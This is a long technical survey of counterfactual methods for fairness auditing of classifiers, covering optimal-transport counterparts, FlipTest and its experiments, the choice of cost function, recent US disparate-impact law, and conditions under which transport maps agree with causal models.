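Liu and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, replaces the backtracking conditional with optimal transport. It is aimed at models in which several settings of the background factors could have produced the same record. Let μ be the distribution of the factors given the record, and M the set of settings that would produce the desired outcome under the unchanged equations. The method finds the distribution q on M that solves

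minimise W₂²(μ, q)

W₂² is the smallest average squared distance needed to move μ onto q. Unlike the matching of people across groups, this transport moves one person's possible background factors and requires a known causal model.

The paper's first theorem shows that moving each possible setting to its nearest point in M solves the problem. Suppose a feature equals U² and the record shows 4, so U is 2 or −2. To explain how the feature could have been 9, the method moves 2 to 3 and −2 to −3. The loan applicant's record determines her background factors exactly, so there is only one point to move. With both factors in dollars, the method raises her salary by $2,000 and her U by $4,000, as above.

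The second theorem connects this method to that of von Kügelgen and colleagues. For any one record and question, some backtracking conditional gives exactly the transport solution. The result is modest because the conditional may differ for every record and question. A conditional that ignores the actual factors and draws from q would also work, as it would for any distribution on M. The theorem shows that the transport solution is a legitimate backtracking answer, but not that it is the right one. Liu and colleagues call the preference for the least movement a modelling choice.

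They also study a version that requires the alternative background factors to be independent of one another, as the original ones are. They prove that every optimal solution then gives a single outcome for fully recorded cases in a class of models that includes many with additive noise. In one of their examples, the unrestricted method gave two outcomes equal probability, and adding the independence requirement left only one. The requirement makes optimal solutions much harder to compute.

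All the experiments use invented models. In three of these models, Liu and colleagues checked whether the results of an intervention could have arisen under the original equations. All of the results could have in one model, 88% in another and none in the third. Interventions can therefore describe cases that the original equations would never produce, which is also one of the complaints about nearest counterfactuals.

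### Statements about the classifier alone

Wachter and colleagues reject the demand for causal grounding, at least for most purposes. They compare an explanation to a statement about someone's beliefs. If a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, he would not have trusted her had she been born under another sign. This correctly describes his reasons whether or not astrology is true. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes how the classifier's output depends on its inputs, regardless of the causal relations outside the classifier.

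They admit that treating the features as independent is naive, but think modelling the causal relations between them would be worse. To explain a diabetes score this way, an organisation would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain that model to a patient. They accept that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model could help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

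Karimi and colleagues suggest calling these explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", since they involve no causal reasoning about the world. The new name would discourage applicants from reading an explanation as a forecast. But "counterfactual" is still accurate, because a classifier is itself a mechanism, and "with a balance of $30,000 in this record, the program would have approved it" is a true counterfactual about that mechanism.

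This defence is strongest when counterfactuals are used to check a record for mistakes. If a bank has entered a balance of $25,000 for an applicant who has $30,000, correcting it changes only that entry and any features the bank computes from it. The independence assumption is then true. The defence also covers explanations that help someone understand a decision or challenge the classifier's reliance on a feature.

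It does not cover advice, which Wachter and colleagues include among the aims of explanations, because the result of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A nearest counterfactual is safe as advice if the features to change have no causal descendants, or if the lender promises to honour it whatever else changes. Otherwise the applicant needs at least a warning that other features may also change, and preferably a forecast that accounts for those changes.

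The objection is more serious for fairness audits because the error is harder to notice. An applicant who follows bad advice finds out when she reapplies, but an auditor who holds the wrong features fixed gets a reassuring result. In the invented economy described earlier, a bank refuses a woman who earns £42,000 but would have earned £52,000 as a man. Her nearest counterfactual is a woman who earns the required £50,000. This correctly describes the bank's rule but treats her income as unrelated to her sex.

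Suppose a second bank adds £10,000 to every woman's income before applying the same threshold. In this economy the adjustment exactly cancels the effect of sex, so the bank satisfies counterfactual fairness. But it refuses a man who earns £45,000 and would accept a woman with the same income. If changing sex counts as a small distance, that woman is his nearest counterfactual. An auditor using nearest counterfactuals would therefore find evidence of discrimination at the second bank and none at the first. The finding about the second bank is correct in that the bank does use sex directly, which the law may forbid. An auditor can detect the proxy at the first bank only by letting income change along with sex.

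## FlipTest and the matching of people across groups

An auditor can let income change along with sex by using a causal model or by matching people across groups. With matching, the auditor compares the refused woman with a man whose position among men is similar to hers among women, and checks whether the bank would lend to him. FlipTest, by Black and colleagues, makes such comparisons for a whole group at once. It requires data on both groups and a way to run the classifier, but no equations for how sex affects income.

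### Two piles of points

We can picture each woman in a dataset as a point whose coordinates are her features, with an equal share of sand on each point. Each man is also a point, but with a hole instead of sand. Moving sand between two points takes more effort the less alike the two people are. Optimal transport is the way to move all the sand so that it exactly fills all the holes with the least total effort.

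Suppose two women and two men apply for a job. The table gives the cost of each pairing, where cost is the squared L1 distance and 20 points on a test count as much as one year of experience.

| | Carl (3 years, score 80) | Dan (7 years, score 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (2 years, score 60) | 4 | 25 |
| Beth (6 years, score 80) | 9 | 4 |

Pairing Ann with Carl and Beth with Dan costs 8, and the only other complete matching costs 34. Ten women and ten men would allow 3.6 million complete matchings, but standard algorithms find the cheapest without trying them all. For n women x₁, …, xₙ and n men, the problem is

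minimise (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where c is the cost and f assigns every woman a different man.

Groups of unequal size need shared partners. With two women and three men, each woman holds half the sand and each man has room for a third, so one man has to take sand from both women. Each woman's counterpart is then a mix, two thirds one man and one third another. In general one chooses a coupling π, where πᵢⱼ is the amount of sand that goes from woman i to man j:

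minimise Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

Each of the n women must send out 1/n of the sand, and each of the m men must receive 1/m.

With a single feature and a cost such as squared distance, the cheapest plan pairs people of equal rank:

T(x) = F′⁻¹(F(x))

Here F(x) is the share of the first group at or below x, and F′⁻¹ gives the value that has the same share of the second group at or below it. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) give the example of a woman who is 5 ft 4 in tall, whose counterpart might be a man who is 5 ft 10 in. With several features there is no single ranking, and they find the resulting maps hard to estimate and interpret.

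### From a map to a flipset

An auditor who uses FlipTest first chooses a cost function, which measures how dissimilar two people are. Black and colleagues concede that it isn't easy to decide which people count as similar. They use the squared L1 distance because it gave reliable results, and say that the method can use any other cost function.

The next step is to find the map. Exact algorithms become too slow for large datasets, and an exact matching says nothing about a person who was not in the data. The researchers therefore train a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks with opposing aims. The generator G turns a woman's features into those of a possible man. The critic D scores how unlike the real men each result looks. The generator learns by minimising

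L = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

The first term penalises counterparts who do not look like real men, and the second penalises counterparts who differ a lot from the original woman. The first term is the same for every G that reproduces the men in the data exactly, so among these, minimising the loss means minimising the cost, and the result is an optimal transport map for any positive λ. No trained network reproduces the men exactly. In practice, a higher λ keeps counterparts closer to the original women but makes them resemble the men less well, and the researchers tuned λ separately for each experiment. The counterparts are synthetic records that should resemble the men in the data but need not match any of them.

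The auditor then runs the classifier h on every woman and on her counterpart. The women whose decisions differ from their counterparts' form the flipset, which has two parts:

F⁺ = women with h(x) = 1 and h(G(x)) = 0
F⁻ = women with h(x) = 0 and h(G(x)) = 1

"Positive" and "negative" refer only to the label. If 1 means "hire", the women in F⁺ did better than their counterparts, but if 1 means "high risk", they did worse. With an exact matching of equal groups, the difference in size between F⁺ and F⁻ reflects only the gap between the groups' rates. The separate sizes add information because two large flipsets of similar size can leave the rates nearly equal.

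Finally, the auditor writes a transparency report, which ranks the features for each part of the flipset, once by the average of x − G(x) and once by the average of its sign. Suppose three people in a flipset have 1, 1 and 4 more arrests than their counterparts, and are 9 years younger, 1 year older and 2 years older. The average differences are 2 arrests and −2 years. The average signs are 1 for arrests and 1/3 for age, so arrests differ more consistently.

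Black and colleagues caution that being in a flipset does not prove that someone suffered discrimination, since the difference in treatment may be justified. They also caution that FlipTest's report shows only association, so a feature can rank first because it correlates with the one the classifier uses. They recommend following up with methods that change a classifier's inputs directly to measure each one's influence.

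### A risk list, a hiring rule and a law school

The first experiment uses Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a set of arrest records compiled to predict who would be involved in violent crime. Earlier work had found little bias in models trained on it, so the researchers built a biased one. It labels a person high risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both features in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation younger than average is therefore high risk if their narcotics arrests are about half a standard deviation above average. Narcotics arrests correlate weakly with race (r = 0.12) and are arguably a poor predictor of violence.

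Of the 3,683 black people whom the model labelled high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it labelled low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black people labelled low risk had high-risk counterparts. Those 1,290 people were younger than the black subjects as a whole and had more narcotics arrests, which the transparency report ranked first on both measures. A second biased model also gave weight to having been the victim of a shooting or an assault. It produced 1,968 flips from high risk to low and none from low to high, and all three planted features were prominent in the report.

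The researchers also matched people within the same true risk category, in the spirit of equalized odds. Among people who were truly low risk, 499 of the 5,002 black subjects wrongly labelled high risk had low-risk counterparts, with no flips in the other direction. (The high-risk labels in these tests add up to 6,570 black subjects, against 3,683 in the first test. The paper does not explain the difference.)

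Among the truly high-risk, 216 of the 1,568 black subjects labelled high risk flipped, as did 102 of the 3,767 labelled low risk. The 102 seem to be a side effect of the matching. The 629 truly high-risk white people were all quite young, so some older black people were matched with younger white people, and the model predicts higher risk for younger people. When groups differ this much, a complete matching can pair people who are not much alike.

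The second experiment tests for unfairness that group rates hide, using the invented hiring data on hair length and work experience and a classifier trained to equalise hiring rates. The classifier hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. An auditor who compared only those rates would probably not have investigated further. But 715 women were rejected while their counterparts were hired, and 1,215 women were hired while theirs were rejected.

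The women who did worse had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their counterparts and hair 0.5 standard deviations longer. Those who did better had 0.6 less experience and hair 1.6 longer. Since the classifier's weights are 1.2 for experience and 1.4 for hair length, the first group's differences lower a woman's score relative to her counterpart's by about 0.9, and the second group's raise it by about 1.5. The classifier had equalised the rates by rewarding long hair, which disadvantaged short-haired people of both sexes.

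The law-school experiment compared transport counterparts with counterfactuals from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. A classifier predicted whether a student would be in the top half of the class from LSAT score, GPA, race and sex. The causal model turned 811 unfavourable predictions for black students into favourable ones, and the transport map turned 835. Neither produced flips in the other direction. On average, the counterparts in the flipset had LSAT scores 1.88 standard deviations higher under the causal model and 1.43 higher under transport.

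The researchers call the results "nearly identical", but this test was easy to pass. The classifier placed no black students in the top half, so neither method could produce a flip from favourable to unfavourable. It also used race directly, so changing race alone may have flipped many predictions, however the scores changed.

FlipTest differs in principle from FairTest, an earlier tool by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for subgroups within which decisions correlate with the protected attribute. The test data have one feature, the number of prior arrests, which averages three in the first group and one in the second. A classifier labels people with no arrests low risk and people with two or more high risk, and decides at random for people with exactly one.

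FairTest detected a correlation of 0.25 to 0.29 between group and decision, but a weaker one in every subgroup it then examined, because people with equal numbers of arrests get equal treatment. FlipTest matches people by rank instead. Someone in the first group with two to four arrests gets a counterpart with one arrest (the paper states this the wrong way round). Of 10,000 people in the first group, 2,572 flipped from high risk to low and none flipped the other way.

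The right comparison depends on what arrests measure. If they are strong evidence of future crime, the right comparison is between people with the same number of arrests, as in FairTest. If they mostly reflect where the police patrol, that comparison hides the bias. Black and colleagues accept that FairTest is the better tool where the features can justify a difference in outcomes.

### How much of a flipset is noise

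Errors in the map also produce flips. To measure them, the researchers gave two groups of 10,000 people three features with the same distribution in both groups and three that differed. They trained a deliberately erratic classifier on the first three features with random labels. An exact map between the full distributions would leave those three features unchanged, so nobody would flip. But 167 people flipped one way and 148 the other, about 3% of those with each label.

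The Chicago flipset contains 3.1% of all the black subjects, the same share as the noise produced in this benchmark, so it is less impressive than its raw size suggests. But noise flips people both ways in similar numbers, whereas the Chicago rule flipped 1,290 in one direction and 4 in the other, and the flips affected 35% of the people labelled high risk. A simple rule like the Chicago one should also generate less noise than an erratic classifier.

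Exact matching was less stable than the network. The experiment mapped a normal distribution to itself using samples of 500, redrew the samples 100 times and tracked where one fixed point went. The point should have stayed roughly in place, but exact matching moved it much more than the network did. Exact matching also pulled an outlying point towards the average, more strongly as the number of features grew. This happens because it must match each person to someone in the sample, and an unusual person rarely has an equally unusual partner there.

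Stability does not guarantee accuracy, however. The researchers also trained maps in the reverse direction, from white people to black people and from men to women. An exact map gives the same pairs whichever group one starts from, so the same share of each group should flip. The table gives these shares, calculated from the published counts and group sizes. (The paper's own table of reverse maps appears to swap the labels for the hiring data; the rows here follow its main text.)

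| Pairs that flip | Original map | Reverse map |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, black person high risk | 1,290 of 41,560 (3.1%) | 815 of 16,465 (4.9%) |
| Hiring, woman does better | 1,215 of 10,000 (12.2%) | 1,075 of 10,000 (10.8%) |
| Hiring, man does better | 715 of 10,000 (7.2%) | 774 of 10,000 (7.7%) |
| Law school, white student does better | 835 of 1,008 (83%) | 8,943 of 14,649 (61%) |

Black and colleagues judge the results from the two mapping directions consistent overall. The same group does worse in both, but the law-school shares differ by 22 percentage points. If the reverse map is more accurate, about 615 black students should have flipped, not 835, and the close match with the causal model's 811 would be partly luck. For the truly high-risk people in Chicago, the two maps even differ on which group does worse, which the researchers attribute to the small number of white people in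 that category. An auditor should therefore treat the size of a flipset as a rough estimate and train maps in both directions before relying on it.

### What the cost decides

The choice of cost can change a flipset even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the employer in the first example hires anyone with at least five years' experience, which means Beth and Dan. When Ann is paired with Carl and Beth with Dan, nobody flips. If one test point instead counts as much as one year, that matching costs 882, while pairing Ann with Dan and Beth with Carl still costs 34, so the matching changes. Ann now does worse than her counterpart and Beth does better than hers. Both women are therefore in the flipset, although the employer still hires one woman and one man.

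The law-school experiment used features on their original scales, so one point of GPA counted the same as one point on the LSAT. The same choice gave Wachter's group a counterfactual with a GPA of 8.4. A transport map is partly protected from such results because its output has to resemble real students, but the cost function still makes it match students mainly on LSAT score.

Categorical features are harder still, because the data contain no measure of how far a nurse is from an electrician. Fernandes Machado and colleagues replace each category with a set of probabilities predicted from the person's other features, and transport those. In German credit records, one prediction model gives a borrower whose loan was for equipment probabilities of 76% for equipment, 15% for other and 9% for car, while another gives 69%, 20% and 11%. This method avoids ordering the categories arbitrarily, but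 the borrower's counterpart also depends on the model used to predict the probabilities.

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that if a classifier's scores have exactly the same distribution in both groups, some transport map pairs people across the groups so that both people in each pair get the same score. When the groups are of equal size, ranking each group by score and pairing equal ranks produces such a map. An auditor who can choose the map after seeing the scores could therefore clear any such classifier, including one that favours weak candidates in one group and strong candidates in the other.

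They also suggest that, when two classifiers are equally fair by group rates, the one whose score-based map has the lower cost is preferable, because that cost measures how different the people are whom the classifier treats alike. For FlipTest, the lesson is to choose the cost function before looking at any decisions and to report how the flipsets change under reasonable alternatives.

### Whether the law requires a causal link

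Black and colleagues give a legal reason for doing without causal models. Disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the UK cover rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. They argue that neither requires a causal relationship with the protected status, so a test of counterfactual fairness could miss discrimination that a court would recognise. The COMPAS scores, for example, passed Rho and colleagues' causal test despite a 25-point gap between groups.

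The argument is right that a plaintiff in a US disparate-impact case need not show that her sex caused her rejection. She also need not show that the employer intended to discriminate. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* contrasts this with the constitutional standard, which requires intent. But the argument leaves out that under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, she must show that a particular practice of the employer causes the disparity. FlipTest can point to a suspicious feature, but showing that the feature produces the gap takes a further experiment, such as retraining the classifier without it and comparing the results.

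The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. US enforcement of this law has changed a great deal since FlipTest appeared. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, issued one to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). According to the Justice Department, it found the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional.

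The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the practice "specifically caused" the disparity, and offer evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. On this reading, a flipset alone would be of little use. An employer could still be liable for the hair-length rule, but almost certainly not for a rule based on work experience.

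The opinion does not have the legal weight of a court ruling, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*, but it will probably make complaints to the EEOC harder to win. The National Law Review reported that no court had yet addressed the opinion's interpretation, Congress had not amended Title VII, and employees could still sue on their own. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the agency's withdrawal as an opening for private plaintiffs to challenge hiring software. New York and New Jersey expanded their own disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

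Outside employment, the federal government has retreated further. Title VI of the same Act covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department and the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor have adopted rules that limit it to intentional discrimination, according to a list by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI themselves because of a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, the National Law Review notes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rules, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

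The legal case for a test without causal assumptions is weaker in the US than it was in 2019, mainly because fewer agencies will act on a statistical disparity. Such a test is still reasonable for an employer facing a private suit or a state regulator, provided that someone follows up the flipset with evidence about what the classifier does.

### Later versions and retests

The best-known commercial descendant keeps the name but drops the transport. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* describes a measure in Amazon's SageMaker service that compares each member of a disadvantaged group with the most similar members of the other group:

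FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n

Here F⁺ counts people with an unfavourable outcome whose neighbours had a favourable one, F⁻ counts the reverse, and n is the size of the disadvantaged group. Unlike a transport map, nearest-neighbour matching lets many people share one neighbour. In the arrest data, the nearest neighbour of a person with three arrests is another person with three arrests, whom the classifier treats identically. The measure would therefore be close to zero, although FlipTest found 2,572 flips in one direction. Its approach is closer to FairTest's than to FlipTest's.

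*ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing models, also uses nearest neighbours. It reports the absolute value of the same ratio, so the score does not show which group does worse. It warns that the test is inaccurate on small datasets and adds synthetic people to fill the gaps. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, which contains its version of the test, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to a notice in AWS's *Recall Difference (RD)*.

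Academic work has instead tried to make the maps easier to interpret. In *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) move one feature at a time, in the order of an assumed causal graph, and each move is a simple matching of ranks. For the law-school data, they assume that GPA influences LSAT. A black student at the 80th percentile for GPA among black students gets the GPA at the 80th percentile among white students. The method then finds her LSAT percentile among black students with her original GPA, and gives her the score at that percentile among white students with her new GPA.

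The table compares this method with ordinary optimal transport and with Fairadapt, which uses a causal graph and quantile regression. For each method, the table gives the average rise in black students' predicted probability of an above-median grade when the method replaces them with white counterparts.

| Classifier | Fairadapt | Optimal transport | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.372 |
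| Does not use race | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The agreement is less informative than it looks, because any map that fully reproduces the white students' features must give the same average, however it pairs individuals. Individual results can differ more. In a simulated example, a person with a score of 18.2% has a counterpart with 61.4% if the first feature influences the second, 56.3% if the influence runs the other way, and 56.5% under ordinary transport. With a threshold of 50%, the decision would change under all three, but with a threshold of 60% it would change only under the first.

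Other researchers use transport to repair a model instead of testing it. Kim and colleagues train classifiers with a penalty on the average difference in score between matched people. The adjustment in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* ranks each student among students of the same group and estimated ability, then replaces her prediction with the average of the groups' predictions at that rank. If a woman's predicted grade is 2.8 and men of equal ability and rank get 3.2, she and the men all receive 3.0 when the groups are the same size.

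In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (March 2026), Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues extend sequential transport to split a disparity into the parts that run through different features, and apply the method to race in the COMPAS data. They treat race as having no causes in their graph, but stress that this is a convention, not evidence that nothing else affects both race and the other features. They do not call the result a causal effect of race without further assumptions, and instead describe it as a breakdown of the differences between the groups. De Lara and colleagues, who regard part of their theory as a foundation for FlipTest, work out when a transport map recovers causal effects.

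## When a transport map gives the causal answer

A causal model finds a woman's male counterpart by recomputing her features, while a transport map matches her with the men in the data. De Lara and colleagues describe both results as couplings, so we can ask when they are the same.

### Causal counterfactuals as couplings

Let A be the protected attribute, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let X be the other features. A causal model pairs the features a woman has with those she would have had as a man, X(A←0). Over all the women, these pairs have the joint distribution

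π* = distribution of ( X, X(A←0) ) given A = 1

π* pairs the women's recorded features with hypothetical ones, which may be quite different from those of the men in the data.

A transport-based counterfactual model pairs the women's recorded features with the men's. De Lara and colleagues require that this pairing, called a coupling, reproduce both groups' distributions and be symmetric, so that if Ann's counterpart is Carl, then Carl's is Ann. They also allow one person to have several counterparts with different weights. These requirements are weak enough that a coupling that pairs every woman equally with all the men satisfies them, but an auditor learns nothing from it about any particular woman. De Lara and colleagues therefore focus on the coupling with the lowest average squared Euclidean distance between the paired people.

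### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to causal models without loops, in which one can solve the equations to get the features as a function of the protected attribute and the background factors, X = f(A, U). It has five further conditions:

- Group and features have no hidden common cause. In symbols, the background factors behind A are independent of U.
- No feature in X is a cause of A.
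- One can recover the background factors from the record. For each value a, the function f(a, ·) never gives two values of U the same features, so it has an inverse.
- Each group's features have a continuous distribution with finite second moments, meaning that the squares of the features have finite averages.
- The causal map, T*(x) = f(0, U) with U recovered from x, is the gradient of a convex function.

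If all five hold, T* is the optimal transport map for squared Euclidean distance.

With a single feature, the last condition means that T* never decreases, so of two women, the one with the higher score never gets the counterpart with the lower one. With several features, a smooth map must meet two requirements. First, a woman's experience must affect her counterpart's income at the same rate as her income affects the counterpart's experience, and likewise for every other pair of features. Second, for any two women, the arrow from the first to the second and the arrow from the first's counterpart to the second's must form an angle of at most 90 degrees.

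Under the first two conditions, the men in the data reliably show what the women as a group would have been like as men. De Lara and Ganassali use a medical model in which these conditions fail. A gene makes people more likely to smoke, and both the gene and smoking affect health. Giving up smoking would not change anyone's gene expression, but smokers and non-smokers differ in it. Any map that turns one recorded group into the other must therefore change it for somebody, so no choice of cost can make the map causal.

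Researchers usually accept these two conditions for sex and race, because none of the recorded features causes a person's sex or race. But the way the data were collected can still violate them. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) found in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* that women in the Adult data were much more likely than men to be in their early twenties, and more likely to be black. Being female does not make anyone younger, so they attributed this to the sampling. They kept only white people and dropped men at random until the ages matched, which left 26,052 of the 48,842 records. An auditor who ran a transport test on the full data would give many young women older male counterparts, and so count part of the effect of age as an effect of sex.

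When these conditions fail, the error can be large. If Rho and colleagues' causal graph for the COMPAS scores is right, the whole 25-point gap between the groups comes from common causes of race and score, but a transport map counts all of it as an effect of race.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof first shows that the causal coupling is a map, T*. A woman's record determines her background factors, so she has exactly one causal counterpart. The proof then shows that T* is a transport map from the women to the men. Background factors are independent of group membership, so women and men have the same distribution of them. The features the women would have had as men therefore have the same distribution as the men's actual features.

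The third step uses results by Yann Brenier and Robert McCann. Only one transport map between two continuous distributions is the gradient of a convex function (ignoring differences on a set of probability zero), and that map has the lowest average squared distance. So if T* is the gradient of a convex function, it is the optimal transport map.

The first two steps show only that T* is one of infinitely many transport maps. The last condition distinguishes it from the others, but no data on the two groups can confirm that condition, because every transport map fits the same two distributions. An auditor who uses the theorem therefore still relies on a causal assumption. That assumption concerns the shape of the causal map, and although it is no easier to test than a full set of equations, it is easier to state.

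### When everyone moves by the same amount

The clearest case that meets the conditions is a linear model with additive background factors:

X = MX + wA + b + U

The matrix M holds the effects of the features on one another, and the vector w holds the direct effects of the protected attribute. Solving for X shows that a change from a to a′ moves everybody by the same vector:

T*(x) = x + (I − M)⁻¹ w (a′ − a)

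In the loan model from earlier, the formula adds three years of experience and £10,000 of income to every woman's record, as Pearl's three steps did for the refused woman.

One can see without the theorem why optimal transport agrees. For any map, the average squared distance equals the squared distance between the two groups' averages plus the variance of the individual moves. The data fix the first term. A shift moves everyone by the same amount, so the second term is zero, and it is positive for any other map. (By a similar argument, a shift also minimizes FlipTest's squared L1 distance, although other maps may tie with it.) An auditor who knew that the model was linear could skip the transport algorithm and shift each individual by the difference between the averages.

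The theorem also covers some non-linear models. De Lara and colleagues construct one in which the causal map multiplies every feature by the same factor and then adds a constant to each.

They illustrate the linear case with the law-school data. Following Russell and colleagues, they assume that race shifts both the entrance-exam score and the grade-point average, so the causal map adds one fixed number to every black student's exam score and another to their grade-point average. They then estimate an optimal transport map from 800 students of each race. The two maps behave in fairly similar ways, as Black and colleagues had found with FlipTest.

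Some of the causal counterparts, however, have grade averages above 4.0, the top of the scale. This shows that the linear equations are wrong, at least for students with high grades. If they were right, the shifted black students would have the same distribution as the white students, none of whom has an average above 4.0. The transport counterparts stay within the scale because the map has to reproduce the white students' grades. The map matches some unusual students badly, probably because the data contain few people like them. Even a realistic counterpart may not be the causal one. Once the linear model fails, only an untested assumption about the shape of the true causal map supports treating the transport counterparts as causal.

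### Three women and three men

A small example shows what happens when that assumption is false. Three women score 50, 60 and 70 on a test and three men score 60, 70 and 80. An employer accepts anyone with at least 65. Let U be a background factor that is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. Two causal models fit these scores perfectly:

Model 1: women score 60 + U, men score 70 + U
Model 2: women score 60 + U, men score 70 − U

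In Model 1, a woman with score x would have scored x + 10 as a man. In Model 2, she would have scored 130 − x. Optimal transport pairs the scores in order, which matches Model 1 and gives a total squared distance of 300. The pairing in Model 2 has a total squared distance of 1,100.

| Woman's score | Her decision | Transport counterpart | Causal counterpart, Model 1 | Causal counterpart, Model 2 |
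|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Refused | 60, refused | 60, refused | 80, accepted |
| 60 | Refused | 70, accepted | 70, accepted | 70, accepted |
| 70 | Accepted | 80, accepted | 80, accepted | 60, refused |

The transport test changes the decision only for the woman who scored 60. If Model 2 is true, being a man would have changed the decision for all three women. The woman who scored 50 would have got the job, and the woman who scored 70 would have lost it. The same problem would arise if scores were spread evenly from 50 to 70 for women and from 60 to 80 for men, so it is not caused by having only six people.

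The other two methods give different answers for the woman who scored 60. An attribute swap compares her with a man who also scored 60. The employer refuses him too, so the swap shows no difference. Her nearest counterfactual instance is a woman with 65, so the explanation is that she needed five more points, with no reference to her sex. Both answers describe the pass mark correctly but leave out the ten points by which men outscore women on average.

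A much smaller departure from Model 1 than a complete reversal also changes the result. Suppose the women with 50 and 60 would have scored 70 and 60 as men, while the woman with 70 would still have scored 80. One decision flips, as in the transport test, but it is the decision for the woman with 50. There are six ways to match the three women with the three men. Two flip only the decision for the woman with 60, two flip only the decision for the woman with 50, and two flip all three decisions. If the groups have the same background factors, the auditor can be sure that sex changed at least one decision, but cannot tell from the scores which women were affected.

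### When one feature's change depends on another

With several features, transport can miss the causal answer even when every feature rises with its own background factor. De Lara and colleagues give this counterexample:

X₁ = U₁
X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂

Changing A from 0 to 1 leaves the first feature unchanged and adds the first feature's square to the second. The person's first feature therefore affects the counterpart's second, but the person's second does not affect the counterpart's first. Because these cross-effects are not symmetric, the causal map cannot be a gradient.

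Take two people with A = 0, whose features are (3, 0) and (2, 2). Their causal counterparts are (3, 9) and (2, 6), at squared distances of 81 and 16, or 97 in total. Exchanging the counterparts reduces the total to 37 + 50 = 87. Optimal transport minimizes this total, so it does not produce the causal pairing. The exchange also changes both people's first feature, which A does not affect.

De Lara and Ganassali show how restrictive the condition is. If a model has no loops and its background factors can be recovered from the record, its causal map is triangular, meaning that with the features in causal order, each counterpart feature depends only on the person's values for that feature and earlier ones. They prove that a triangular map can be an optimal transport map only if each counterpart feature is a non-decreasing function of the original value of that feature alone. The original loan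 model meets this requirement because, although experience affects income, every woman's income rises by £10,000 whatever her experience.

Optimal transport no longer gives the causal answer after a simple change to the loan model. Suppose women and men start on the same pay, but each year of experience adds £2,000 to a man's income and only £1,000 to a woman's. Men still have three more years of experience on average. In thousands of pounds, a woman's income is now 20 + E + Uᵢ and a man's is 20 + 2E + Uᵢ. A woman with experience E and income I would have had an income of I + E + 6 as a man, so the increase depends on her experience. An auditor may well be looking for unequal pay of this kind.

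For example, a woman with four years of experience and an income of £30,000 would have had seven years and £40,000 as a man. If the background factors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of three years and £3,000, and a year of experience counts as much as £1,000 in the distance, her transport counterpart has 8.5 years and £43,600. A bank that lends to anyone earning £42,000 or more would refuse her causal counterpart but accept her transport counterpart, so she would wrongly appear in the flipset.

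Optimal transport maps can also be inconsistent with each other when there are more than two groups. Suppose two features are the coordinates of points on a clock face. The first group has members at 12 and 6 o'clock, the second at 2 and 8, and the third at 4 and 10. The optimal matchings pair 12 with 2 and then 2 with 4, so going through the second group takes 12 to 4, but the optimal direct matching from the first group to the third pairs 12 with 10. This cannot happen in a causal model where each record determines its background factors, because the same factors produce a person's features in every group. De Lara and Ganassali show that optimal transport maps lack this consistency in general, so an audit of three racial groups may use maps that no single causal model could produce.

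### Matching in causal order

De Lara (2025) notes that plain transport does not constrain causal order. Two methods add this constraint by matching features one at a time along a causal graph.

The earlier is by Plečko and Meinshausen, whose software, fairadapt, supplied one of the three columns in the law-school comparison of sequential transport. Their example is a graph in which gender affects education, and both affect salary. To find what a woman's record would have been had she been male, the method takes two steps:

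1. Find the share of women with at least her education, and give her the education level that the same share of men reach.
2. Find her salary rank among women with her education, and give her the salary at that rank among men with the education from step 1.

The order matters because ranking each feature separately loses the connection between features. De Lara and colleagues point out that, in their height and weight data, matching each measurement by its own rank produces a set of women whose builds are not representative of real women's.

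The method assumes rank preservation among people with the same causes, which Plečko and Meinshausen call the quantile preservation assumption. They concede that nobody can test it but give several reasons to accept it. It keeps the two worlds as close as possible, and as the difference between the groups shrinks to zero, each person's counterpart becomes that person. They also argue that a counterfactual world in which very successful people lost their high ranks would be hard to call fair. This last reason is about what people deserve and gives no evidence about what would have happened to them.

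If the assumption is false, the method still guarantees similar treatment of the groups as a whole, but the individual counterparts may be wrong. The three-score example has only one feature, so there is no causal order to add, and the method would make the same mistake as optimal transport by pairing 50 with 60 even if Model 2 were true.

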